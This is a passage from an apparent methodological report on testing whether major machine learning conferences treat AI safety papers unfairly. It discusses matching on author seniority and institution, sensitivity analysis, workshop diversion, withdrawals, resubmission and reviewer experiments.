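Authors also revise papers between submissions, so a later acceptance may reflect a better paper. The study measured how much the text had changed and found that adjusting for this barely affected the results, but that would need to be checked again for safety papers. The next conference also draws on many of the same reviewers. If they share a dislike of safety research, they will reject the paper again, and the tester will mistake repeated prejudice for independent evidence that the paper was weak. A later acceptance is therefore more informative than a later rejection, especially when it comes soon after the first decision and the text has hardly changed.

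## Matching papers on content, author seniority and institution

Safety papers may differ from other papers in authorship as well as subject. If newer authors write a larger share of safety papers than of other papers, and conferences accept newer authors' work less often, safety papers will have a lower acceptance rate even if the subject doesn't influence the decisions. Author experience would then be a confounder, a factor that differs between safety papers and others and also affects acceptance.

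Suppose a conference accepts 20% of papers by new authors and 32% of papers by experienced ones, whatever the subject. New authors write 60% of safety papers but only 40% of other papers. The acceptance rates are then

safety papers: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 32% = 24.8%

other papers: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 32% = 27.2%

The raw gap of −2.4 percentage points comes entirely from seniority. It equals the difference in the share of new authors (20 points) multiplied by the difference in acceptance rate between new and experienced authors (12 points). The gap disappears if the tester compares new authors only with new authors and experienced authors only with experienced ones. If senior researchers at famous laboratories instead write an unusually large share of safety papers, their advantage could hide a real disadvantage for safety papers.

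In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how review scores varied with institutional prestige across more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, which hides authors' names from reviewers. They sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and separated papers posted on arXiv before reviewing began, whose authors a reviewer could easily identify, from papers posted only after the decisions or never. Even without an early preprint, the mean score rose by 0.050 points per tier, or about 0.45 points from the bottom tier to the top, which is almost a third of the difference between the average accepted and the average rejected paper that year. With an early preprint, it rose by 0.071 points per tier. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.008) when Zhao and colleagues averaged the tiers of all authors, but not when they used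 only the first author's (p = 0.31).

Institutional prestige is only a rough guide to seniority. Zhao and colleagues also tried citation counts and similar career measures, and scores mostly rose with those too. But they could find the first author's publication record for only 2,626 of the 5,912 papers that had a decision and whose first author listed a researcher identifier.

Under anonymous review, scores could still rise with authors' prestige, either because their papers are better or because reviewers guess who wrote them. Guessing seems to be hard. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), twenty graduate researchers read titles and abstracts and ranked five possible authors for each paper. They put the true author first only 11% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from random guesses, perhaps because the four wrong candidates were experts in the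 same field. Reviewers may do better because they see the whole paper, including its references. Whichever explanation is right, if scores rise with authors' standing, a fair comparison of safety papers with other papers has to account for it.

### How a matched comparison works

A matched comparison pairs each paper with another that is as similar as possible in everything recorded except the feature under study. The most detailed example for ICLR is *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which examines whether area chairs favour prestigious institutions.

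The study started with 10,289 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 and kept the 5,313 borderline ones, which had three or four reviews and a mean score between 5 and 7. It ranked institutions by how many of their papers ICLR had previously accepted, then averaged the ranks of each paper's authors. It matched each of the 1,585 papers in the top 30% by this average with one of the other 3,728.

The matching program searched for pairs of papers from the same year with the same individual scores, such as two 2017 papers that each had scores of 6, 5 and 5. Among those, it gave priority to pairs with similar abstracts. It also tried to make the two groups similar in their main keywords, their mix of ten topics, the tone of their reviews, their readability, and their numbers of authors, figures, references and sections. Partners could have different keywords as long as each keyword was about equally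 common in both groups.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the matching had worked. For each feature they calculated

standardised difference = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

and aimed for less than 0.1. Readability had differed by 0.285 before matching and differed by 0.06 afterwards. All but one of the features met the target. They also trained a classifier to tell from the recorded features which group a paper belonged to. If the groups are truly alike, it should do no better than a classifier trained on randomly shuffled group labels. It did not do significantly better, either for papers with three reviews (p = 0.19) or for those with four (p = 0.64). These checks cover only what Chen and colleagues recorded. Two groups could pass all of them and still differ in originality.

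The decisions for the 1,585 pairs were as follows.

| | Partner accepted | Partner rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Top-30% paper accepted | 633 | 178 |
| Top-30% paper rejected | 218 | 556 |

Area chairs made the same decision on both papers in 1,189 pairs, so these pairs don't show which group they preferred. In the other 396 pairs, they accepted only one paper. The paper from the more prestigious institutions was accepted in 178 of these and rejected in 218, an odds ratio of 178 ÷ 218, or 0.82 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00, p = 0.050), where 1 would mean no preference. Overall, area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from more prestigious institutions and 53.7% of the papers matched with them. Before matching, the rates were 51.2% and 51.7%, so most of the difference appeared only after matching.

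Chen and colleagues were surprised to find no favouritism, so they tried a stricter design. They matched papers from the top 20% with papers from the other 80%, and penalised any pair whose average institution ranks were less than 80 places apart. This raised the typical difference within a pair from about 74 places to about 109, but left only 1,051 pairs. When only one paper in a pair was accepted, it was the more prestigious one in 115 cases and the less prestigious one in 139, for an odds ratio of 0.83 and an interval from 0.64 to 1.07.

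Both designs draw on the same 5,313 papers, so their similar results are less reassuring than they look. If area chairs marked down papers from prestigious institutions, one might also expect the effect to grow with the difference in prestige, but it did not. Chen and colleagues call the evidence weak. They point out that the papers from less prestigious institutions may have been more original than their scores suggested, in which case area chairs were right to prefer them.

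### Why another study found the opposite

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) fitted a logistic regression to decisions at ICLR 2020, using the mean reviewer score and whether the paper came from one of the ten highest-ranked universities. At the same score, papers from those universities had higher odds of acceptance, with an odds ratio of about 1.42 (interval 1.04 to 1.95, p = 0.028). The difference was equivalent to an extra 0.15 points on the score.

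They next included the last author's reputation, measured by citations per paper, because the last author is usually the most senior. By their calculation, reputation added 0.16 points for an average last author and 0.29 points for one at the very top, both compared with an author whose work nobody has cited. The difference between a top author and an average one is only about 0.14 points, similar to the effect of a top-ten university. With reputation in the model, the university effect shrank to about 0.12 points and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.072), although Tran and colleagues still describe it as significant.

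Three universities accounted for most of the effect. The advantage was 0.31 points for Carnegie Mellon, 0.31 for MIT and 0.58 for Cornell. The 303 papers from Google and DeepMind had no clear advantage, and the 92 from Microsoft had a disadvantage of half a point (p = 0.003), so the results don't suggest a general preference for famous names.

Chance may partly explain why two careful studies of the same conference disagree about the direction of the effect, since both intervals end close to 1. The studies also defined prestige differently. Tran and colleagues ranked only universities, while Chen and colleagues ranked institutions by their past ICLR papers, which would put large companies near the top. If Microsoft's papers did as badly in Chen and colleagues' data as in Tran and colleagues' data, they would have lowered the prestigious group's results. A paper with one author at MIT and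 three at little-known universities would count as a top-ten paper in one study but could easily fall in the bottom 70% in the other. Tran and colleagues also entered such a paper once for each institution, which counts a single decision several times and can make a result look more certain than it is.

The two studies also control for different things. Tran and colleagues adjusted only for the mean review score, while Chen and colleagues matched on the tone of the reviews. Suppose reviewers give papers from famous universities the same scores as other papers but warmer comments, and the comments influence area chairs. Tran and colleagues would count the resulting acceptances as an advantage for famous universities, but Chen and colleagues would find no advantage. Chen and colleagues' data also cover six years, while Tran and colleagues' regressions cover only 2020.

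*Bias at the Borderline* shows that results for the same set of papers can depend on how a top institution is defined. At equal scores, area chairs accepted borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. With a top-ten cutoff, the gap almost vanished and had opposite signs in the two halves. Neither top-25 gap passed a stricter test that shuffled the labels, but a gap of 2.8 points in the 2026 data did (p = 0.033). The newest evidence therefore favours a small advantage for well-known institutions.

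An advantage of that size would barely change the comparison between safety papers and others. If 60% of borderline safety papers lacked a top-25 author, compared with 50% of other borderline papers, a 2.8-point penalty for lacking one would create a false gap of only 0.28 points. Seniority and institution matter more through their link with reviewer scores, where the differences are larger and affect every submission.

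### What posting on arXiv adds

Authors who post a preprint before the decision reveal their names to anyone who looks, and they also have higher acceptance rates. Wang and colleagues found average acceptance rates of 49.4% for papers on arXiv and 32.7% for others at ICLR from 2017 to 2020, and suspected that the papers on arXiv were also better. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found the same pattern in data up to 2025.

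Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of posting from the quality of the papers. They matched each of 1,486 ICLR papers that were on arXiv before the reviewing deadline with a similar paper that was not, using 18 features of the papers and their authors. The posted papers still had an advantage of roughly 10 percentage points. But they also received more than twice as many citations in the three years after they first appeared online, which suggested that they were better in ways the 18 features did not capture.

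To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used citations as a negative control outcome, meaning a result that paper quality affects but early posting does not. Any difference between the groups in the share of highly cited papers must then come from something other than posting, so they subtracted it from the difference in acceptance. They repeated this with nine definitions of "highly cited", and the effect fell below 4 points in seven of them. With the two strictest definitions based on three years of citations, it was −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The correction is valid only if early posting does not attract extra citations, which nobody can verify.

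Studies also disagree about who benefits from preprints. Tran and colleagues found that a preprint added 0.67 points to the scores of papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, and almost nothing to the scores of others. They chose these three universities because of their earlier results, so the estimate is probably too high. In *Bias at the Borderline*, the penalty for lacking a top-25 author was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint and 0.2 points among the rest. Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference between institutions, and before the correction their estimates were lower for the top ten (about 2 points) than for the others (about 12).

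A tester can study safety papers without settling this question if they match papers on whether a preprint was posted before reviewing began, since safety researchers may post their work more or less often than others.

### What to match safety papers on

To adapt Chen and colleagues' design, the tester would pair each safety paper with a paper on another subject. The tester should match the papers on features that were fixed before reviewers saw them.

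| Feature | How to record it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Match exactly | None |
| Type of contribution | New method, benchmark, experiments on existing models, theory or argument | Can hide a bias against one type |
| Experience | First and last authors' earlier papers at the three conferences | Misses work published elsewhere |
| Institution | Past acceptances, plus whether it is a university, company or nonprofit | Rankings often omit companies and nonprofits |
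| Compute | Trained a large model, trained a small one, or used existing models | Few papers give exact figures |
| Preprint | On arXiv before reviewing began | Reviewers may not have seen it |

An author's experience has to be measured as it stood at the submission deadline. Zhao and colleagues collected their citation counts in May 2026, months after the decisions, so the counts may include citations gained because a paper was accepted. Earlier conference papers are easy to date, and they show how much practice an author has had at writing for these reviewers, which is directly relevant. A philosopher or physicist who moved into safety research could be very senior and have no such practice.

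Standard institution rankings work poorly for safety papers. *Bias at the Borderline* used a ranking of computer science departments and counted every unranked institution, including company laboratories, as outside the top 25. A paper written entirely at Anthropic would therefore be in the same group as one from an obscure university. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate companies, but did not rate organisations that the model classified as neither universities nor companies, which could include safety nonprofits. This could affect many papers, because about a quarter of the accepted safety papers whose full text was available had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. Recording the kind of institution separately from its rank avoids treating these organisations as obscure.

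Compute, meaning the processing power available for experiments, is a plausible confounder because larger experiments may impress reviewers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an association between access to graphics processors (GPUs) and acceptance, though they note that institutional resources and reputation may contribute to it. They also found that only 16.5% of papers on large general-purpose models stated how many GPUs were used. For 140 papers, they could compare the published GPU count with the first author's own answer, and 46% of those authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Matching on exact published GPU counts would therefore discard most papers and mismatch many of the rest. Broad compute categories are less precise, but a reader can assign almost every paper to one.

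Matching on the type of contribution needs particular care because MacKinlay and Riedel complain that the conferences have little use for conceptual work. If reviewers reject conceptual papers on every subject, pairing conceptual safety papers with other conceptual papers will show no gap, and the complaint will look unfounded. Without this match, most of the comparison group would be experimental papers, and the gap would include the penalty for conceptual work. Both results are useful because the difference between them estimates how much of the gap comes from safety researchers writing more papers of a kind that the conferences accept less often.

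Matching each safety paper with only one other paper wastes data when a conference receives more than ten times as many non-safety papers. With 1,500 safety papers and an acceptance rate of about 28%, one match per paper could reliably detect a 4.6-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates, and five matches per paper could detect a 3.6-point gap. Some safety papers will have no acceptable match. The tester should report how many there are and what they are about, because the result doesn't apply to them.

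### Why the abstracts should not match too closely

Chen and colleagues could match papers on content because they were studying institutions, and a university can produce a paper on any subject. In a study of safety papers, content is the feature being studied, so the closest match to an abstract about deceptive language models is usually another safety paper. A program limited to papers without a safety label will pick ones that narrowly missed the definition, such as papers on hallucination or on attacks against image classifiers.

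Suppose a conference accepts 28% of ordinary papers, 24% of papers on these neighbouring subjects and 23% of safety papers. Pairs with similar abstracts would show a gap of −1 percentage point, while pairs matched on experience, institution and type of contribution would show a gap of −5. If reviewers distrust everything that sounds like safety, the first comparison would hide most of the effect. Labelling errors make this worse, because safety papers that the labeller missed are among the most likely partners. If three in ten partners were mislabelled safety papers, the gap of −1 would shrink to −0.7.

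The tester still needs to measure what kind of paper each one is. One solution is to have a language model describe every paper without mentioning its subject, for example that it proposes a training method, tests it on three models against five alternatives and includes no proofs. The program can then match on these descriptions. To check them, the tester can train a classifier to guess from the description alone whether a paper is about safety. If the classifier succeeds easily after matching, either the descriptions still reveal the subject or the two groups contain different kinds of work, and reading a sample of pairs should show which.

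### When to match on reviewer scores

Chen and colleagues matched on reviewer scores because they were interested only in area chairs, who make their decision after the reviews are in. Reviewers of a safety paper know its subject from the title, so their scores may reflect any dislike of that subject. Matching on scores would remove that part of the disadvantage. In the earlier example of harsher reviewers, matching on experience and institution would show the whole gap of −4 points, but also matching on scores would reduce it to zero.

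The tester should therefore make two comparisons. The first uses pairs matched only on features fixed before reviewing, and estimates how a paper's subject affects the whole process. The second uses pairs that also have the same scores, and estimates how much area chairs add to that effect. Because scores are noisy, the papers in these pairs may still differ in quality. For the second comparison, matching on each individual score, as Chen and colleagues did, is better than matching on the mean. Restricting the sample to borderline papers also selects by score, so it belongs only in the second comparison.

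### Could an unrecorded difference explain the result?

Matching can't balance unrecorded differences between papers. For example, safety papers might come from teams with less time to polish their work. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. Chen and colleagues mention such an analysis but did not do one.

Suppose a tester has 1,500 pairs. The conference accepts both papers in 90 pairs and neither in 840. It accepts only the safety paper in 240 and only its partner in 330. The acceptance rates are 22% for the safety papers and 28% for their partners, so the gap is −6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points.

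If the subject made no difference and the partners were truly alike, each would win about half of the 570 split decisions. A hidden difference could tilt them. Write Γ (gamma) for the odds that the partner wins when the subject has no effect. The expected share of split decisions that go to the partner is then

Γ ÷ (1 + Γ)

With Γ = 1, the partner should win 285 of the 570 on average, and 330 wins would be very unlikely by chance. The tester gradually raises Γ until the result is no longer significant, which happens here at about 1.16.

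Comparing 1.16 with the effect of a known confounder helps show whether it is large. In the opening example, where acceptance rates were 24.8% and 27.2%, not matching on seniority would have meant a Γ of about 1.13. The result would therefore barely hold with one hidden confounder as strong as seniority, and two together could explain it. Chen and colleagues' result is much more sensitive to hidden confounders. With Γ at only 1.05, their 218 losses against 178 wins have a p-value of about 0.14.

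The tester can also look for direct evidence of hidden differences. The same authors' papers on other subjects may be a useful control. ICLR reveals the names of rejected authors, so the tester can find these papers, match them in the same way and calculate their gap. If safety papers have a gap of −6 points and the same authors' other papers have a gap of −4, most of the gap probably comes from the teams, leaving about −2 points for the subject. Elazar and colleagues' correction with citations won't work here, because a paper's subject affects how many people cite it.

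Comparing each author's safety papers with their other papers holds constant many factors that are hard to record, such as writing skill, connections and access to computing power. It leaves out anyone who writes only about safety, whose work may be the most unusual. It also assumes that authors put equal effort into both kinds of paper. A doctoral student whose main project is on computer vision may put less effort into a safety paper, while a committed safety researcher may put less into papers on other topics. Comparing the results for authors who mostly write about safety with those for authors who rarely do would give some idea of how much this matters.

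## Accounting for papers sent to workshops, withdrawn or never submitted

Matching makes the comparison between submitted papers fairer, but it covers only the papers that authors chose to submit. Researchers may instead send a safety paper to a workshop or a specialist conference, or only post it online. This selection changes the acceptance rate of safety papers if the unsubmitted papers are better or worse than the submitted ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the write-up of the 2026 classification of accepted papers, describes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts as a large part of safety work, but does not count them.

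### Where safety work goes

Workshops are short meetings on a single subject that independent organisers run alongside a main conference. Neu and Paquette list 44 in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, including ones on interpretability, technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment and the safety of AI agents. The interpretability workshop is in its third edition. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the previous edition, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people.

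Workshop organisers seldom announce how many papers were submitted and accepted, so attendance is easier to find. ICML's interpretability workshop received about 800 submissions, according to an unconfirmed figure in a 2026 online thread. If that is roughly right, this one workshop received more papers in a single year than the 657 interpretability papers accepted by the three main conferences from 2019 to 2026.

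Many of those papers were probably also submitted to a main conference. The workshop is non-archival, so presenting a paper there does not count as publishing it. Its call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), welcomed papers already accepted at ICML, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unpublished work. Only the unpublished work could include papers diverted from the main conferences, and some of it probably consisted of early versions of later submissions. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also took papers under review elsewhere but excluded any that a conference had already accepted, so the rule change could explain part of any growth since then.

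A tester can search ICLR's open records for the titles and authors of workshop papers to count how many were also submitted there. At ICML and NeurIPS, the same search would find little except acceptances. Six papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, appeared at ICML's governance workshop in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a policy analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and a classifier that detects hidden model training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. The classifier paper could easily be a main-track paper. If ICML or NeurIPS had rejected it first, the tester could learn that only from its authors.

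The available workshops also change from year to year. ICML accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals, NeurIPS 102 of 454, and ICLR 40 of 135. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* complains that the field lacks a consistent, dedicated venue. A subfield may therefore have an alternative to the main track one year and none the next, which could change the number and quality of its main-track submissions.

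Special tracks divert papers more completely than workshops do, because authors can't have the same paper under review in two tracks at once. Conceptual safety work often suits a position track, and tests for dangerous abilities suit the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets. A tester who counts only the main track will miss papers sent to either.

Public records of position papers are also misleading. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) examined 191 papers from OpenReview. Of the 95 from NeurIPS, 40 (42%) had been accepted. The track's real acceptance rate was about 8%, and the public sample's was higher because most authors had withdrawn their rejected papers from public view. Of the 96 from ICML, 73 (76%) had been accepted. According to the study, neither percentage from the public sample should be treated as an acceptance rate.

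The NeurIPS position track may have affected submissions elsewhere too. NeurIPS acknowledges that the track's 2025 decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines for resubmitting to other venues. Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics. The organisers attributed this partly to submissions that belonged in the main track and partly to the reviewers' expertise. For 2026, they planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. If technical safety authors then find the position track more welcoming, some will submit there instead of to the main track, and the main track's acceptance rate for safety papers could change even if its reviewing stays the same.

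Specialist conferences probably divert fewer papers. The proceedings of IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, list 58 items from July 2026, including one about which tasks people would like robots to take over. Even if all 58 were safety papers, they would be few compared with the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. The 2026 call for the conference on AI, Ethics and Society covers subjects such as environmental impact and resistance to AI, so that conference may also attract few papers on misalignment.

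Work that was never submitted includes preprints, company reports and posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum. *An alignment journal features and policies*, from the team behind the planned alignment journal, says that online distribution is very fast but that only the most popular work reliably gets expert scrutiny. Universities regard this scrutiny as informal, so academics have more reason to submit than people at companies or nonprofits, but we can't infer from this which group writes better papers.

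### How diversion changes the acceptance rate

Suppose researchers write 1,000 safety papers, of which 300 are strong and 700 are weaker. A conference would accept 50% of the strong papers and 20% of the weaker ones. If the researchers submit all 1,000, the conference accepts 150 strong papers and 140 weaker ones, or 29% of the total.

If half the strong papers are never submitted, perhaps because their authors work at companies and are content with a preprint, the conference accepts 75 strong papers and 140 weaker ones, or 215 of 850 (25.3%). If half the weaker papers go to workshops instead, it accepts 150 strong papers and 70 weaker ones, or 220 of 650 (33.8%). The acceptance rate falls by almost four points in the first case and rises by almost five in the second, even though reviewers and area chairs apply the same standards throughout.

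In general, if a share d of the papers stays away,

change in acceptance rate = d ÷ (1 − d) × (rate for all papers − rate the absent papers would have had)

In the first case, d is 0.15 and 50% of the absent papers would have been accepted, so the acceptance rate changes by 0.15 ÷ 0.85 × (29 − 50), or −3.7 points. Diversion doesn't change the rate if the absent papers would have been accepted as often as the submitted ones. Papers on other subjects also go to workshops, so the gap between safety papers and others changes only if diversion affects the two groups' rates differently.

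Diversion can also hide the disadvantage that the tester is looking for. In an earlier example, a conference accepted 30% of 900 experimental safety papers and 10% of 100 conceptual ones, or 28% overall. If researchers hear about these odds and stop submitting conceptual papers, the acceptance rate for safety papers rises to 30%, even though the conference has become no fairer and no longer receives conceptual safety work.

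ICLR has its own selection problem because it publishes rejected papers with their authors' names. In a survey of machine learning researchers, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that do this. More than half of them mentioned resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to rate a paper lower when they know another conference has rejected it. Respondents' comments also suggested that openness discourages people from submitting weaker papers. If safety authors worry less than others about a public rejection, they will submit more of their weaker papers to ICLR, and their acceptance rate will be lower there than at a conference with closed records. A tester can't check this by repeating the count at ICML or NeurIPS.

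### Withdrawal after reviews

Withdrawal has become much more common. By Paper Copilot's counts, authors withdrew 13% of ICLR submissions in 2021, 23% in 2022 and 26% in both 2025 and 2026. Most, but not all, withdrawn papers had poor reviews. In Paper Copilot's 2026 data, the highest mean score of a withdrawn paper was 6.5, more than a point above the average for accepted papers.

If the tester counts withdrawn papers as not accepted, different withdrawal rates have little effect on the acceptance gap when few of those papers would have been accepted. Suppose authors withdraw 30% of safety papers and 25% of other papers, and that ICLR would have accepted 5% of the withdrawn papers in each group. Withdrawals then lower the acceptance rate by 1.5 points for safety papers (5% of 30%) and by 1.25 points for the others, which adds only a quarter of a point to the gap. The effect becomes serious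 if authors withdraw safety papers that had a real chance of acceptance. If ICLR would have accepted 20% of the withdrawn safety papers, withdrawals would lower the acceptance rate for safety papers by six points.

A tester can compare withdrawal rates between safety papers and other papers with the same initial scores. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, a paper withdrawn after the submission deadline stays on OpenReview and its authors' names become public immediately, so the tester can ask them why they withdrew. A paper withdrawn before the deadline disappears from the site, so the tester can't count it later.

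### Resubmission

Most figures so far describe the chance that one submission succeeds. Authors care more about whether their paper ever gets in. If each try has a chance p of success and the authors are willing to try up to k times,

chance of eventual acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A paper with a 27% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted has a 61% chance of being accepted within three tries. With a 22% chance each time, that falls to 53%. A disadvantage of 5 points per submission therefore becomes about 9 points per paper.

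The gap peaks at three or four tries and falls to 4 points after ten (96% and 92%). The lower rate mainly delays very persistent authors, who would need 4.5 submissions on average, compared with 3.7 at the higher rate.

How often authors resubmit a paper can affect whether it eventually gets in more than how reviewers treat it. If conferences accept 27% of submissions on every subject, but safety authors submit each paper once while others submit theirs up to three times, 27% of safety papers and 61% of the others eventually get in, a difference of 34 points even though reviewers treat them equally.

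Resubmission also affects the raw gap, because a rejected paper counts as another submission each time it comes back. Take the 1,000 papers from before, 300 of them strong. Conferences accept 290 in the first round, and the other 710 are resubmitted. A smaller share of these are strong, so conferences accept only 187. In the third round they accept about 127 of the remaining 523. In total they accept 604 papers from 2,233 submissions, or about 27% per submission. A group of equally good papers that are never resubmitted would have a rate of 29%. If safety authors resubmit more than others, their acceptance rate per submission will look about two points lower, even though more of their papers are eventually accepted.

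The formula slightly overestimates the share of papers that are eventually accepted. In the same example, with p at 29%, it gives 64%, but the actual figure is 60%, because stronger papers tend to be accepted earlier, leaving weaker ones to be resubmitted.

Decisions on successive submissions of the same paper can differ for reasons other than luck. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, and interviewed authors. After a rejection, the original reviewers no longer have influence over the authors, and the next reviewers may not raise the same concern. Similarly, if one set of reviewers objects that a safety paper is too speculative, the next set might not. One safety paper, on how language models' safety training affects mainly the first few words of an answer, won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025 after NeurIPS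 had rejected it. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track for refutations, cites the senior author as saying that the key contributions had not changed significantly. A tester who looked only at NeurIPS would have counted this paper as rejected.

Estimates of how many rejected papers reappear differ widely. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. *Bias at the Borderline* traced about 70% of its rejected papers to a later record, but it included only borderline papers, which authors have more reason to resubmit. The 24,900 also seem to include withdrawn papers, since Paper Copilot lists about 17,200 rejections and 7,600 withdrawals for those years. Failed searches may explain some of the difference too, because a paper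 with a new title is easy to miss.

This uncertainty is a problem for any study of safety papers that relies on automatic matching. More safety work may end up on websites that no index covers. If the software finds 80% of the later versions of papers on other subjects but only 60% of those on safety, safety papers will seem to be abandoned more often after a rejection. *Catalyst Papers* found only 280 papers that ICLR had rejected and then accepted in a later year, so following papers within ICLR alone would miss most later successes.

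### ICLR's submission limits for 2027

ICLR introduced two limits for 2027, after submissions grew faster than its supply of reviewers. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person must have published at least one paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers the main conferences and several journals in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI. If authors exceed a limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

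The first limit will hardly matter, because fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, according to ICLR. The second could affect safety research more than most subjects, because the list leaves out workshops, IASEAI, and the conference on AI, Ethics and Society. A philosopher or lawyer who has published on AI safety only in those places counts as new, as does a physicist with a long record in physics. ICLR acknowledges that the rule may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers, as well as junior researchers with a backlog of good papers to resubmit. Newcomers are exempt if an experienced mentor is a co-author, which should protect many papers from training programmes such as MATS.

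In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Given the overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, that works out to roughly 12% of papers with no author on the committee and 31% of the others. These figures must be rough or based on different starting totals, because a quarter would be almost 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in ICLR's retrospective.

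Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers were in this group. If it included 30% of safety papers and 20% of other papers, the acceptance rates would be 25.3% and 27.2%, a gap of −1.9 points unrelated to subject. If the limit then removed a quarter of the papers without a reviewer, among both safety papers and other papers, the rates would rise to 26.4% and 28.0%, and the gap would shrink to −1.6 points. Someone comparing 2026 with 2027 might conclude that reviewers had become more favorable to safety papers, although only the mix of submissions had changed.

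A quarter is only a guess. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer had an author who submitted more than one such paper, and each of those authors could still have submitted one. But the new policies may discourage people whom the limit doesn't directly affect. In its call for papers, ICLR tells first-time authors to keep working if they aren't sure that their paper is substantial and correct, and asks experienced authors for "slow science". Some newcomers may also offer authorship to a qualified researcher who did none of the work, and the organisers say they are watching for this. Such papers would seem to come from more experienced teams than they did, which would make matching papers by author experience unreliable.

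The simplest precaution is to analyse 2027 separately and to repeat the analysis for every year using only papers with at least one qualified author. The tester should also separate the random desk rejections from the rest, since they don't depend on a paper's quality or subject. ICLR 2027 decisions are due in December 2026.

### Following preprints to their final venue

A better design would start from existing papers, whether or not anyone submitted them. The tester could take machine learning preprints first posted on arXiv in 2024, identify the safety papers from the first version of each abstract, and match them with preprints on other subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* already has an experimental trend line for arXiv and suggests adding forum posts. Forum posts need a separate analysis, because many were never meant to be papers and most other subjects have no equivalent.

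The sample should include only preprints that appeared before any conference had decided on them. Many researchers wait for an acceptance before they post a paper, so including papers posted later would make the acceptance rate look too high.

The tester then asks the authors where they submitted the paper, in what order and with what result. Authors who never submitted it explain why, and those who presented it at a workshop say whether that was a substitute for a main conference or a step towards one. These answers keep the tester from counting every preprint in a conference template as a rejected paper. The tester follows each paper for at least two years, comparing authors and text as well as titles. Papers that could not be found go in a separate category from those whose authors confirm that they gave up.

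Invented results for 1,000 preprints of each kind show what such a study could separate.

| | Safety preprints | Other preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted to a main conference | 600 | 800 |
| Eventually accepted | 330 | 480 |
| Accepted, as a share of those submitted | 55% | 60% |
| Accepted, as a share of all preprints | 33% | 48% |

Among all preprints, the gap is 15 points. If safety authors had submitted 800 papers and conferences had accepted 55% of them, 44% of safety preprints would have been accepted. About 11 of the 15 points therefore come from papers that weren't submitted, and 4 from what happened after submission. This split depends on the unsubmitted papers being as good as the submitted ones, and knowing why authors didn't submit them would help to judge that.

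Not everyone will reply, and authors with a grievance may be especially likely to. The tester can use ICLR's records to compare the results of people who replied with those of people who did not, and give more weight to any under-represented group. The tester can also use these records to check how accurately authors remember their rejections.

Following papers through resubmission also reduces the number of papers the study needs. To detect the difference between a 27% and a 22% chance of acceptance on the first submission, with 80% power, the tester would need about 1,160 papers in each group. The difference after three tries, 61% versus 53%, is larger and needs only about 530 per group. If 40% of authors reply, the tester would have to contact authors about roughly 1,300 safety preprints and the same number of other preprints.

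## Running experiments on reviewers

Every comparison so far, including the matched ones, could mislead because safety papers may differ from other papers in ways that nobody recorded. Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose 200 reviewers read the same paper, and a coin toss decides whether each sees a famous author's name on it. One group may be slightly stricter or better informed by chance, but the margin of error allows for that, and chance matters less as the groups grow. If the reviewers who see the name give clearly higher scores, the name caused the difference.

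The effect of a paper's topic on reviewers' scores is harder to test than the effect of its author's name. Researchers can remove the name from a paper on deceptive language models without changing anything else, but changing the topic to image compression would require different experiments. Any difference in scores could then come from the experiments rather than the topic.

Chen and colleagues describe how two economists, Bertrand and Mullainathan, dealt with a similar problem. They could not change a job applicant's race, so they changed what employers believed about it by sending résumés with randomly chosen names that sounded either African American or white. A tester can likewise rewrite a paper's title, abstract and introduction to change how strongly it is presented as safety research, or can change who reviews it. Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment of either kind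 on safety papers, but several experiments on other questions have designs that could be copied.

### Two committees for the same paper

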